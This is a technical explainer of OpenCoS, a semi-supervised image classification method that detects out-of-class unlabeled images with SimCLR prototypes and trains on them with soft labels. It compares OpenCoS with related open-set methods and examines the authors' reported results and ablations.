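# Jinwoo Shin's work on semi-supervised learning with unseen classes: OpenCoS

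## Semi-supervised learning when the unlabeled data contain unseen classes

OpenCoS is a method for training an image classifier from a few labeled images and a large unlabeled collection, when many of the unlabeled images may belong to none of the labeled classes. Jongjin Park, Sukmin Yun, Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin developed it at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, where Shin leads a machine-learning group, ALIN-Lab. They posted their paper, *OpenCoS* (2021), on 29 June 2021 and revised it twice the following summer. The published version, by Park, Yun and colleagues (2022), appeared in the workshop proceedings of the European Conference on Computer Vision (pages 134 to 149), as part of a workshop on learning from limited and imperfect data. Park and Yun contributed equally, according to the lab's publication list (alinlab, *Publications*).

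OpenCoS first learns a representation of the images without using any labels. It then uses this representation to score how different each unlabeled image is from the labeled classes. Instead of discarding the images that seem not to belong to those classes, it trains on them with soft labels, which assign a probability to each labeled class.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labeled set and a large unlabeled one. This is useful because every label costs money, while unlabeled images are nearly free. Researchers usually test such methods by taking a fully labeled dataset and deleting most of the labels, which guarantees that every unlabeled image belongs to one of the labeled classes. In real collections, this may not be true. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, gave the example of someone who wants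 to recognize ten faces, has a few photographs of each, and adds a large set of photographs of random people. Hardly any of the added photographs will show one of the ten.

An unlabeled image is an in-class sample if its true class is one of the labeled classes, and an out-of-class sample otherwise. Unlabeled data that may contain out-of-class samples are called open-set. Researchers have not settled on a name for semi-supervised learning with such data. *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) lists "safe" and "open-set" semi-supervised learning among the names used for much the same setting.

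### The standard losses

Write f(x) for the classifier's output on an image x: one probability per labeled class, adding up to 1. On labeled images, training minimizes the cross-entropy H(y, f(x)), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class y. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Unlabeled images have no y to compare with, so many methods use a consistency term instead. They make two altered copies of an unlabeled image u, say u′ and u″, by cropping, flipping or recoloring it, and penalize the classifier for giving different answers on the two. The whole loss is then

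$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_L} H\big(y, f(x)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|B_U|}\sum_{u\in B_U} d\big(f(u'), f(u'')\big)$$

where B_L and B_U are the batches of labeled and unlabeled images at one training step, d is some measure of distance between two predictions, and β sets how much the unlabeled part counts. Typically, as Oliver and colleagues note, the correction flows through only one of the two copies, and the prediction on the other serves as a fixed target. The classifier's own output therefore becomes the thing it trains toward.

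Pseudo-labeling goes a step further. When the highest probability on an unlabeled image exceeds a threshold, the method takes that class as the image's pseudo-label and trains on it as if it were true. FixMatch, which Kihyuk Sohn and colleagues introduced in *FixMatch* (2020), joins pseudo-labeling to consistency. It reads a pseudo-label off a weakly altered copy u′ and, if the confidence is high enough (0.95 is the usual bar), trains the classifier to give the same class on a strongly altered copy u″:

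$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FixMatch, unlabeled}} = \frac{1}{|B_U|}\sum_{u\in B_U} \mathbf{1}\big[\max f(u') \ge 0.95\big]\; H\big(\hat{y}(u'), f(u'')\big)$$

with ŷ(u′) the most probable class on u′. Images below the bar contribute nothing at that step.

ReMixMatch, by David Berthelot and colleagues, keeps the full set of predicted probabilities. It takes the prediction on a weakly altered copy of an image and rescales it so that the average prediction over the unlabeled data matches the class frequencies of the labeled set. It then sharpens the result by raising each probability to a power and renormalizing, which increases the largest one. The sharpened prediction is the target for strongly altered copies of the image. The method also blends pairs of images and their targets. The rescaling step relies on the unlabeled images coming from the labeled classes.

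Park and colleagues add OpenCoS to slightly reduced versions of ReMixMatch and FixMatch. Their ReMixMatch uses one strongly altered copy of each image instead of eight. Their FixMatch uses equal batches of labeled and unlabeled images, while the original used seven times as many unlabeled images as labeled ones. The original settings did worse in their tests.

The remaining ingredient, SimCLR, needs no classes. Ting Chen and colleagues published it in 2020 as a form of contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Take a batch of N images and make two copies of each by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. A network turns each of the 2N copies into a vector z. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

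$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The total averages this over every such pair, in both orders. Formally it is a classification problem: given copy i, pick out its partner from the other 2N − 1 copies. Nothing in the formula refers to a label, so an image of an unseen class can take part without anybody having to decide what it is.

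### How a pizza becomes a dog

Suppose the labeled set holds four images of cats and four of dogs, and the unlabeled set, scraped from the web, includes images of pizzas. The classifier has only two outputs, cat and dog, which must add up to 1, so there is no option for "neither". It might assign the first pizza 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, perhaps because the crust is closer in color to the dogs than to the cats.

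That is a weak preference and harmless by itself. But sharpening with an exponent of 2 turns the 0.6 into 0.69. If training fits that target exactly, the next round of sharpening gives 0.84 and the one after that 0.96, even though training has added no information about the pizza. The consistency term does not help either, since a classifier that answers "dog" on every altered copy of the pizza incurs almost no penalty.

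FixMatch does not sharpen predictions gradually. It uses a confidence threshold to exclude doubtful images, but a network can be very confident about an image that resembles nothing in its labeled set. If the network classifies an image of a pizza as a dog with confidence above 0.95, FixMatch trains on it as if it were certainly a dog. The unlabeled data may contain thousands of pizza images, compared with only four labeled images of dogs.

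The harm then spreads to the known classes. To label pizzas as "dog", the network has to change features that it also uses for animals, so round shapes and reddish textures begin to count as evidence for dog. More pizzas then pass the threshold, and a cat on a red cushion may be classified as a dog too. The test set contains only cats and dogs, and the classifier now gets some of them wrong that it used to get right.

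### The evidence from 2018 and 2020

Two studies turned unseen classes in unlabeled data from a plausible concern into a recognized problem. The studies are now dated in that the methods they tested predate FixMatch.

Oliver and colleagues, then at Google Brain, worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. With 4,000 labels and no unseen classes, unlabeled data helped every method they tried. The error rate fell from 20.26% with labels alone to 17.78% with pseudo-labeling and 13.13% with the best method. For the mismatch experiment, they trained classifiers to tell apart the six animals, with 400 labels per class (2,400 in all). The unlabeled images came from four classes at a time, and they varied how many of those four were among the six labeled classes. At 25% mismatch, one of the four had no labels. Across five trials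 per setting, they found that adding unlabeled images from mismatched classes could make a classifier less accurate than using no unlabeled images. They had not re-tuned the methods for the new setting, and said that doing so might narrow the gap.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*, roughly estimated the share of out-of-class images at which semi-supervised methods start to do worse than training on the labels alone. They repeated the six-animal task with 2,400 labels and 20,000 unlabeled images, and added a version on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 60 labels over six digits and 30,000 unlabeled images. In both, they raised the share of unlabeled images from the four other classes and compared five methods with a network trained only on the labeled images. With no mismatch on MNIST, all five clearly beat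 that network. When 40% of the unlabeled images were out-of-class, many of them did worse than it.

Guo and colleagues' own remedy, DS3L, learns a weight for each unlabeled image. It trains the classifier with the current weights, then adjusts them to reduce the loss on the labeled images. This takes about three times as long as ordinary training, but DS3L still gave a gain when more than 60% of the unlabeled images were out-of-class. The weights also separated in-class from out-of-class images better than the classifier's confidence did. At 60% mismatch on CIFAR-10, the weights misranked 10.47% of pairs of in-class and out-of-class images, compared with 15.03% for confidence. Guo and colleagues also prove a safety theorem, but it bounds only the loss on the labeled training images, which a purely supervised model already minimizes, so the theorem by itself guarantees nothing about new images.

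Both designs have a flaw that was not properly examined for some years. If the unlabeled set stays the same size while the out-of-class share rises, the in-class share falls, and the classifier may do worse simply because it has less useful data. In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of in-class samples and only added out-of-class ones. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, FixMatch's accuracy still fell from 61.2% to 36.5%, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on the labels alone. Plain pseudo-labeling fell only from 67.7% to 65.4% and stayed above the labels-only model throughout. But when the added images were MNIST digits, FixMatch improved to about 70%.

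Park and colleagues ran a similar control with four labels per class, and the results were just as mixed. They started from a SimCLR model and trained it further with ReMixMatch (the suffix "-ft", for fine-tuned, marks every method that starts this way). When the labeled data came from CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, adding photographs of house numbers cut accuracy from 16.55% to 9.36%, whereas adding TinyImageNet, a varied collection of everyday objects, raised it to 22.33%. The extra images were also used in the SimCLR stage, so the comparison can't separate any benefit there from harm during fine-tuning. Unseen classes therefore don't always hurt accuracy, but they can hurt it badly, and FixMatch is among the most vulnerable methods.

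### Good models that nobody could pick out

Final accuracy shows only part of the harm that unseen classes cause. In their CIFAR-Animals test, Park and colleagues label only the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, and the unlabeled data contain 30,000 animal images and 20,000 vehicle images. They save the model 50 times during each run and report two figures, each averaged over three runs. The main figure, the median accuracy, is the median test accuracy of the last five saved models, and the other is the accuracy of the best of all 50. MixMatch, in the table below, is the predecessor of ReMixMatch.

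| CIFAR-Animals | Median, 4 labels per class | Best, 4 labels per class | Median, 25 labels per class | Best, 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch-ft | 44.34% | 65.55% | 83.88% | 84.21% |
| ReMixMatch-ft | 47.61% | 64.06% | 81.62% | 83.90% |
| FixMatch-ft | 34.94% | 75.83% | 69.86% | 84.24% |

With four labels per class, FixMatch-ft classifies three quarters of the test images correctly at one point in training, but only about a third by the end. Random guessing among the six classes would give 17%. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as over-fitting on out-of-class samples. This would be consistent with a classifier that is decent early on and then accumulates wrong pseudo-labels. The drop shows that longer training made the results much worse, but it doesn't prove the cause.

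With only 24 labeled images, it is hard to know when to stop training and which model to keep. The "best" column relies on the test labels, and a person with 24 labeled images has nothing comparable. Accuracy on those images is not a reliable guide because the network trains on them. Holding back one per class would remove a quarter of the labels from training and leave a validation set of six. If its errors are independent, a model with 76% accuracy gets at least five of six right only about 56% of the time. A model with 35% accuracy does so about once in 45 tries, which is often enough to matter when choosing among 50 saved models.

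Oliver and colleagues made the general point in 2018. By a standard bound, it takes nearly 20,000 validation images to be 95% sure that a measured error rate is within one percentage point of the truth. The same formula gives about 185 for a margin of ten points, still far more than the 24 labels available here. The median is the realistic figure for someone with so few labels, since it is roughly the result they would get. The gap also narrows as labels increase, though FixMatch-ft still loses 14 points with 25 labels per class.

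Three related problems are easy to confuse with this one. In imbalanced semi-supervised learning, all the classes are known but differ in size, and Shin's lab addressed that case separately in 2020 with a method called DARP. Novel class discovery sorts images from unseen classes into new groups, whereas OpenCoS does not try to identify what those images show. In the usual form of out-of-distribution detection, a trained classifier rejects unfamiliar inputs after deployment, while here the unfamiliar images appear during training and the test set contains only the labeled classes.

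## How OpenCoS detects out-of-class images

Four labels per class are too few to train a classifier whose confidence is reliable enough to keep the pizzas out of training. Much of the work on detecting unfamiliar images relies on this confidence. It involves training a classifier on the labeled images, here the cats and dogs, and setting aside every image on which its confidence is low. But a large network can memorize 24 images. Its confidence on them is then close to 1 whatever it has learned about animals, and a new photograph of a cat may score as low as a pizza.

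More labels help only a little. In *Unknown-Aware Graph Regularization for Robust Semi-supervised Learning from Uncurated Data* (2024), Kong, Kim and colleagues labeled 50 images of each of the six animals in CIFAR-10 and measured how well various models told animals from vehicles. They used AUROC, the chance that a random in-class image scores higher than a random out-of-class one, so guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained only on the labeled images reached 65.8%, and doubling the labels raised this to 67.7%. FixMatch, which also trains on the vehicles, got 54.2% with 50 labels per class.

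OpenCoS avoids the problem by learning what images look like before it uses any labels. SimCLR tends to place images that look alike close together. In *CSI*, an earlier paper from Shin's lab, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that this largely groups images by class. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 without labels, froze the result and fitted one linear layer, which told the ten classes apart with 90.48% accuracy. If the classes already form clusters, a few labels may be enough to show where each cluster lies.

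### From features to a score

OpenCoS first trains a network with SimCLR on all the images, labeled and unlabeled, without using the labels. (For ImageNet, Park and colleagues used a publicly available SimCLR model instead.) For an image x, the vector z(x) is the output of the trained network's projection head, a small two-layer network on top of the main one. SimCLR's loss compares these vectors by cosine similarity, and the detector uses the same measure.

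The labels come in next. For each class c, OpenCoS averages the vectors of its n_c labeled images to get a prototype, and it compares every unlabeled image u with every prototype:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_L,\; y=c} z(x), \qquad \mathrm{sim}_c(u) = \frac{z(u)\cdot v_c}{\|z(u)\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

where D_L is the labeled set. The detection score is the similarity to the closest prototype:

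$$s(u) = \max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}_c(u)$$

To decide how low is too low, OpenCoS computes the same score for the labeled images themselves. With μ_L for the mean of those scores and σ_L for their standard deviation, the threshold is

$$t = \mu_L - 2\sigma_L$$

and any unlabeled image with s(u) < t counts as out-of-class. Suppose the labeled cats and dogs score 0.79 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is then 0.59. A pizza with a similarity of 0.20 to the cat prototype and 0.25 to the dog prototype scores 0.25, well below it.

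OpenCoS detects out-of-class images once, before it starts training the classifier. The detector doesn't change after that, so it can't be corrupted if the classifier starts to mistake pizzas for dogs, but it also can't benefit from what the classifier learns.

### The lab's earlier detector

Two of the four people behind OpenCoS, Jeong and Shin, had also worked on CSI, which stands for "contrasting shifted instances". CSI addresses a neighboring problem, novelty detection: given a training set of normal images, decide whether a new image is of the same kind. Its basic score is

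$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m\ \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \|z(x)\|$$

where the x_m are the training images. It multiplies the similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the new image's own vector. Tack and colleagues found both parts useful, and explained the second by the fact that contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of the images it trains on.

OpenCoS keeps the cosine similarity and drops the rest, and the open-set problem gives good reasons to do so. In CSI, every training image is normal by assumption, so closeness to any of them counts in a new image's favor. OpenCoS pre-trains on the pizzas as well. Each pizza would find a perfect match in the training set, namely itself, so only the labeled images can serve as the reference. Length should also lose much of its value as a signal, because SimCLR has trained on the pizzas just as it has on the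 cats. (Park and colleagues do not give this argument, but it follows from the explanation in *CSI*.)

Replacing individual images with averages can reduce detection performance only slightly. To save computation, Tack and colleagues clustered the training images and compared new images only with the cluster centers. With one center per 100 images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 94.31% to 94.22%. But they still had about 50 centers for a single class, computed from 5,000 images, whereas OpenCoS has one center per class, computed from as few as four images.

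During training, the full CSI method also rotates each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, treats the rotated versions as different images to push away from the original, and teaches the network to predict which rotation was applied. Tack and colleagues tested this by training on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and detecting the other nine. Plain SimCLR reached a mean AUROC of 87.9%, and the full method 94.3%. Pulling rotated copies toward the original, as SimCLR does with its other alterations, lowered the figure to 76.5%. OpenCoS uses plain SimCLR, without the rotations.

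### Good ranking, strict threshold

Park and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-Animals with four labels per class. They kept 20,000 vehicle images in the unlabeled data and varied the number of animal images. The third version of *OpenCoS* gives the results for three mixtures:

| Out-of-class share | Animal images | In-class images kept | Out-of-class images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
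| 40% | 30,000 | 63.61% | 99.76% | 98.10% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 72.19% | 99.66% | 98.50% |
| 67% | 10,000 | 81.10% | 99.55% | 98.90% |

OpenCoS ranks at most 1.9% of pairs in the wrong order. The weights that Guo and colleagues learned misranked over 10% on the same split of animals and vehicles. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but OpenCoS had a hundredth as many labels.

The CIFAR-Animals split also makes detection easier, because it puts cats and dogs on the same side and the detector never has to tell them apart. When Tack and colleagues trained the full CSI method on cats alone, it separated cats from ships with an AUROC of 92.8%, but cats from dogs with only 67.0%.

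The threshold performs much worse than the ranking. Park and colleagues call two standard deviations reasonable because it gives about 95% confidence if the scores follow a bell curve. Only the lower tail leads to rejection, so about 98% of in-class images should pass if they score like the labeled ones. Fewer than 64% pass at the benchmark's usual mixture, in which 40% of the images are out-of-class. The threshold wrongly rejects nearly 11,000 of the 30,000 in-class animal images, and it accepts only about 50 of the 20,000 out-of-class vehicle images.

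Park and colleagues also moved the threshold, at that same mixture. The image counts below follow from their percentages.

| Standard deviations below the mean | In-class images kept | Out-of-class images rejected | Animals / vehicles let through | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.48% | 99.94% | 11,200 / 12 | 76.32% |
| 2 (used throughout) | 63.61% | 99.76% | 19,100 / 48 | 81.08% |
| 3 | 85.55% | 97.22% | 25,700 / 560 | 83.50% |
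| 4 | 98.62% | 74.48% | 29,600 / 5,100 | 81.00% |

Loosening the threshold from two standard deviations to three lets in about 500 more vehicles but recovers about 6,600 animals, and accuracy rises by 2.4 points. At four, about one in seven accepted images is a vehicle, and accuracy falls back to its level at two. A moderately impure set of unlabeled images thus did as well as a much smaller, nearly pure one. OpenCoS still trains on the rejected animals, using soft labels.

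Park and colleagues kept the setting at two in all their experiments without tuning it. This was the fair choice because a user with 24 labels could not reliably find out that three works better. It also means their main results come from a detector that is too strict, at least on this benchmark.

On ImageNet, FixMatch's own loss used all the unlabeled images, including those the detector had flagged. The detector still decided which images could receive pseudo-labels and which received soft labels. Keeping the flagged images in the loss worked better than removing them, and OpenCoS suggests that removal may have left too little data. In the benchmark made of ImageNet's scenery classes, 98.9% of the images are out-of-class.

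### Why the labeled images may score too high

In the second table, only 37% of the unlabeled animal images pass when the threshold is one standard deviation below the labeled mean, and 64% pass when it is two below. The typical unlabeled animal image therefore scores about one and a half standard deviations lower than the typical labeled one, although both come from the same classes. Park and colleagues do not explain this. The following explanation is an inference from their formulas and appears to be untested.

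Each labeled image is part of its own prototype. When OpenCoS scores a labeled cat, it compares the cat with an average of four vectors, one of which is the cat's own. An unlabeled cat has no such advantage. To see how much this matters, suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that any two images of the same class have a cosine similarity of ρ. With n labels per class, the prototype has length

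$$\|v\| = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

and the two kinds of image score

$$s_{\text{labeled}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)/n}}$$

If ρ = 0.5 and there are four labels, a labeled image scores 0.79 and a new image of the same class scores 0.63. With 25 labels, the scores are 0.72 and 0.69. Both approach 0.71 as the number of labels grows.

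In the four-label case, a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.59, as in the pizza example. The typical new cat scores only 0.04 above it, so a slightly unusual cat falls below. A simple remedy would be to score each labeled image against the average of the *other* labeled images in its class. The labeled mean would drop from 0.79 to 0.61 and, with the same standard deviation, the threshold would drop to 0.41. The pizza, at 0.25, would still fall below it. Tack and colleagues took a similar precaution when they plotted how close training images lie to their nearest neighbor in the training set. They used the second-nearest image because the nearest is the image itself.

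This can't be the full explanation, because the number of labels was the same in all three mixtures, yet the share of animals kept rose from 64% to 81% as the number of animals fell. One possible reason is that SimCLR pushes apart any two different images, including two cats. If Park and colleagues repeated the pre-training for each mixture, a smaller share of animals would mean fewer pushes between them and so a higher ρ. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 roughly halves the gap between labeled and new images. Chance may also contribute, since a mean and a standard deviation estimated from 24 images are imprecise. A detection test with 25 labels per class would help settle this, because self-inclusion should then have very little effect, but Park and colleagues report detection figures only for four labels per class.

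### Detectors that came later

Three later papers address weaknesses relevant to OpenCoS's detector, though none tested OpenCoS itself. All three train a detector alongside the classifier and use more than four labels per class.

Kong and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that feature similarity fails to detect out-of-class images when the unseen classes resemble the labeled ones. Their method, UAG, uses the classifier's outputs instead. It trains two classifiers on top of a shared network, one to learn from images that seem in-class and the other to make uncertain predictions on those that seem out-of-class. The second classifier's highest class probability is the detection score.

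With 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10, OpenMatch, which Kong and colleagues treat as a similarity-based method, had an AUROC of 97.9% when the unseen classes were unrelated to the labeled ones, compared with 95.5% for UAG. When labeled and unseen classes both included animals and vehicles, OpenMatch fell to 75.6% and UAG to 90.2%. With 100 labels, the gap widened to 55.3% against 96.4%. Unlike OpenCoS, OpenMatch learns its features from labels, so these results do not apply directly to OpenCoS. But together with CSI's trouble with cats and dogs, they suggest that the 98% on CIFAR-Animals is optimistic. OpenCoS's ImageNet tests include closely related unseen classes, but Park and colleagues give no detection figures for them.

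Even when OpenMatch detected out-of-class images poorly, with an AUROC of 55.3%, its error rate on the labeled classes was 9.2%, compared with 12.9% for FixMatch.

A year later, in *Diversify and Conquer*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) from the same group addressed the problem of rejecting too many images. They argue that when labels are scarce, a detector trained on them classifies almost everything as out-of-class and discards most of the in-class images. Their method, DAC, puts ten classifiers on one shared network and trains them to differ from one another as much as the data allow. Training on the labels keeps the classifiers in agreement on in-class images, but they can disagree on an out-of-class image, such as a pizza, and DAC uses that disagreement to detect it.

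They tested this on the six animal classes with five labels each, close to OpenCoS's hardest setting. FixMatch, which uses all the data without handling out-of-class images, reached 85.6%. Six of the seven earlier open-set methods did worse, including OpenMatch at 47.3% and the group's own UAG at 79.6%. The exception was IOMatch, at 90.1%. DAC reached 89.7%.

These figures are the best results from any point in training, which can greatly overstate how well FixMatch does. In Park and colleagues' runs on the same six animals, with four labels per class, FixMatch's best accuracy was more than twice its median. *Diversify and Conquer* therefore shows that strict rejection can limit how good a model gets, but not that someone without test labels would be better off with plain FixMatch. On CIFAR-100 with half of the classes labeled, again with five labels each, OpenMatch instead beat FixMatch,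 52.4% to 50.4%.

DAC also keeps images below the threshold in training, with a reduced weight that falls with their score. Adding this to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 82.3% to 84.4% on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Another experiment in the paper supports starting with label-free pre-training, as OpenCoS does. On a collection of nature photographs with 810 labeled species and many unlabeled images of others, such pre-training raised FixMatch's accuracy from 13.86% to 20.80%. This beat DAC without pre-training (17.65%), although DAC with pre-training did best (22.87%).

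UAG and DAC also both set their thresholds from the scores of the unlabeled images, so neither depends on the labeled images having typical scores. UAG fits two bell curves to the unlabeled scores, and DAC uses the cut that best divides them into two groups. Since OpenCoS already ranks animals and vehicles almost perfectly on CIFAR-Animals, giving it this kind of threshold might recover many of the lost images there, but nobody has reported trying it.

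*CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) addresses a different fault, overconfidence. A well-calibrated detector is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. CaliMatch measures accuracy on held-out labeled images, grouped by confidence, and trains the classifier and the detector to match their confidence to each group's accuracy. Bae and colleagues tested it on the six animal classes, with 400 labels per class and 60% of the unlabeled images out-of-class. CaliMatch builds on OpenMatch, and in this test it reduced the detector's average calibration error from OpenMatch's 0.126 to 0.064 and raised accuracy from 86.19% to 87.62%.

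Very little of that gain came from the detector. Calibrating only the classifier gave an accuracy of 87.57%. The detector's F1 score, which combines how many out-of-class images it finds with how often the images it flags are out-of-class, rose only from 0.881 to 0.883. On CIFAR-100, calibrating the detector as well added 1.6 points. The method would be hard to use in OpenCoS's setting, though, because Bae and colleagues set aside 10% of each training dataset for validation, and a user with 24 labels has almost none to set aside.

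## How OpenCoS trains on the images it has sorted

After detection, most open-set methods train on the accepted images and discard the rest or give them less weight. OpenCoS trains on both groups, but with different kinds of label.

The accepted images become the unlabeled data of an ordinary semi-supervised method, ReMixMatch or FixMatch. The rejected images get a loss term of their own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OpenCoS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{semi}}(x, u_{\text{in}}) + \lambda\, H\big(q(u_{\text{out}}), f(u_{\text{out}})\big)$$

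Here L_semi is the loss of the chosen method on labeled images x and accepted images u_in, and q is the soft label of a rejected image u_out. The cross-entropy H is the sum of −q_c log f_c over the classes. The weight λ is 0.5 in all the main experiments.

### Pseudo-labels for the surest images

Before this training starts, OpenCoS enlarges the labeled set. It freezes the SimCLR representation, fits one linear layer on the labeled images and uses it to predict labels for the accepted images. It keeps the most confident predictions as pseudo-labels, taking the top 10% when there are four labels per class and the top 1% when there are 25. From then on, OpenCoS treats these images as labeled. If some classes end up with more images than others, it repeats images from the smaller classes to balance the set.

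On CIFAR-Animals with four labels per class, 10% of the accepted images is about 1,900, compared with 24 real labels, so another model predicted most of the labels in the "labeled" set. Unlike FixMatch's pseudo-labels, these stay fixed during training, so they can't drift, but training can't correct the wrong ones either.

The top 10% may be too many. Park and colleagues compared it with the top 1% on CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet and four labels per class, where a linear classifier on SimCLR features gets only about 28% of test images right. Over sixteen combinations of temperature and loss weight, accuracy averaged 37.5% with the top 1% and 36.4% with the top 10%.

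### Soft labels for the rejected images

The soft labels reuse the similarities that the detector has already computed. For class c,

$$q_c(u) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}_c(u)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}_j(u)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim_c(u) is the cosine similarity between the image and the prototype of class c, and the temperature τ is 0.1. Only the gaps between similarities matter. A gap of 0.1 makes one class 2.7 times as probable as another, and a gap of 0.2 makes it 7.4 times as probable.

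Park and colleagues give two examples from CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet. A gazelle, which belongs to none of the ten labeled classes, gets a probability of 77.55% for deer and 16.97% for horse. The ratio is 4.57, so the gazelle must be closer to the deer prototype than to the horse prototype by 0.1 × ln 4.57, or about 0.15. The other eight classes share the remaining 5.5%. A pizza gets close to 10% for every class, so it is almost equally far from all ten prototypes. If its distances to two prototypes differed by only 0.05, one class would be 1.65 times as probable as the other.

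The pizza in the cat-and-dog example has such a gap, with a similarity of 0.25 to dog and 0.20 to cat. Its soft label is 62% dog and 38% cat, which is about what the classifier guessed before training went wrong. But OpenCoS computes this label once and never sharpens it. The target is still 62% dog at the end of training, so the classifier's loss increases if it becomes more confident than that.

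Soft labels also reduce the harm from a threshold that is too strict. For example, a cat image with a similarity of 0.55 to the cat prototype and 0.35 to the dog prototype would fall just below the example threshold of 0.59. OpenCoS would treat it as out-of-class, but its soft label would be 88% cat. Many of the animals that OpenCoS wrongly rejected on CIFAR-Animals may have received similar labels.

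### A uniform label does not ignore an image

Park and colleagues suggest that soft labels help when an unseen class resembles a known one, as gazelles resemble deer. For unseen classes that don't resemble any known class, they write that one can assign uniform labels "to ignore them".

But such images still affect training, because they contribute a gradient unless the prediction already equals the uniform label. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw score for class c is f_c − q_c, the predicted probability minus the label's. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the pizza 90% for dog and splits the rest evenly. The gradient is then 0.8 for dog, which lowers that score, and about −0.09 for each other class, which raises those scores, before the weight λ halves all of these values. The cross-entropy is 4.06, and it reaches its minimum of 2.30 only when all ten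 classes get 10%. The uniform label therefore trains the classifier to be unsure about pizzas, which directly counteracts the process that led it to label them as dogs.

Shin had already used this loss for that purpose in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which studied models that learn CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time and tend to forget the earlier ones. The team drew extra unlabeled images from two huge collections, after removing the classes that appear in CIFAR-100. While a model learned its current classes, they also trained it to give uniform predictions on the extra images and on stored images of earlier classes. The loss they used for this, which they call a confidence loss, is the cross-entropy with a uniform label.

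With ten classes at a time, the confidence loss raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 67.0% in Lee and colleagues' three-step training scheme, and from 62.9% to 65.3% in a simpler one. They attribute the gain to better selection, because a model that is unsure about unfamiliar images is better at finding extra images that resemble the earlier classes. OpenCoS can't benefit this way because it has already finished selecting images.

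One of the hyperparameter tests in *OpenCoS* suggests that the gazelle's resemblance to a deer may not matter. On CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet, Park and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 4. At that temperature, no class can get more than 1.65 times the probability of another. The gazelle's label in the CIFAR-10 example would become about 11% for deer, 10.6% for horse and 9.8% for each of the others. Yet nearly uniform labels did just as well as informative ones. With λ at 0.5, accuracy went from 36.38% to 36.55% with four labels per class, and from 55.62% to 55.91% with 25. The smallest λ in the test was 0.1, so it doesn't measure how much the rejected images contributed on this benchmark.

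### Separate batch normalization

Batch normalization is a type of layer that keeps a network's features on a common scale. For each feature a, it computes

$$\hat a = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \delta$$

where μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the current batch, and γ and δ are a learned scale and shift. At test time, the layer uses running averages of μ_B and σ_B from training.

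Out-of-class images can distort these averages. If a feature averages 2 on cats and dogs but 6 on pizzas, an even mixture averages 4. At test time, when all the images are cats and dogs, the layer would subtract 4 from the feature instead of 2.

OpenCoS therefore uses a second set of batch-normalization layers for the rejected images but shares all other weights between the two groups. Park and colleagues took the idea from adversarial training, where researchers had used separate layers for clean images and for images altered to fool the network.

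### What each part adds

Park and colleagues added the parts one at a time to ReMixMatch-ft, on CIFAR-10 with house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as the out-of-class images and four labels per class:

| Version | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ReMixMatch-ft alone | 22.53% | – |
| Detection, with rejected images left out | 50.87% | 28.34 |
| Soft labels for rejected images | 55.25% | 4.38 |
| Separate batch normalization | 56.70% | 1.45 |
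| Pseudo-labels for the surest accepted images | 58.02% | 1.32 |

Detecting the rejected images and leaving them out accounts for about four fifths of the total gain of 35.5 points, although OpenCoS presents the use of those images as its distinctive feature. Soft labels and separate normalization together add a worthwhile 5.8 points.

The last two gains are less certain. Each row is an average over three runs with the same 40 labeled images, and the runs in the last three rows have a standard deviation of about one point. The full method's accuracy on this benchmark varied more, by about seven points, when Park and colleagues changed the labeled images in their main tests. They also added the parts in only one order, so the table doesn't show what pseudo-labels would contribute without soft labels.

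The gain from soft labels has at least three possible causes. The classifier may benefit from being unsure about unfamiliar images, from resemblances between classes, or from in-class images that the detector wrongly rejected. Resemblance is the least likely of the three on this benchmark, because house numbers look little like any CIFAR-10 class.

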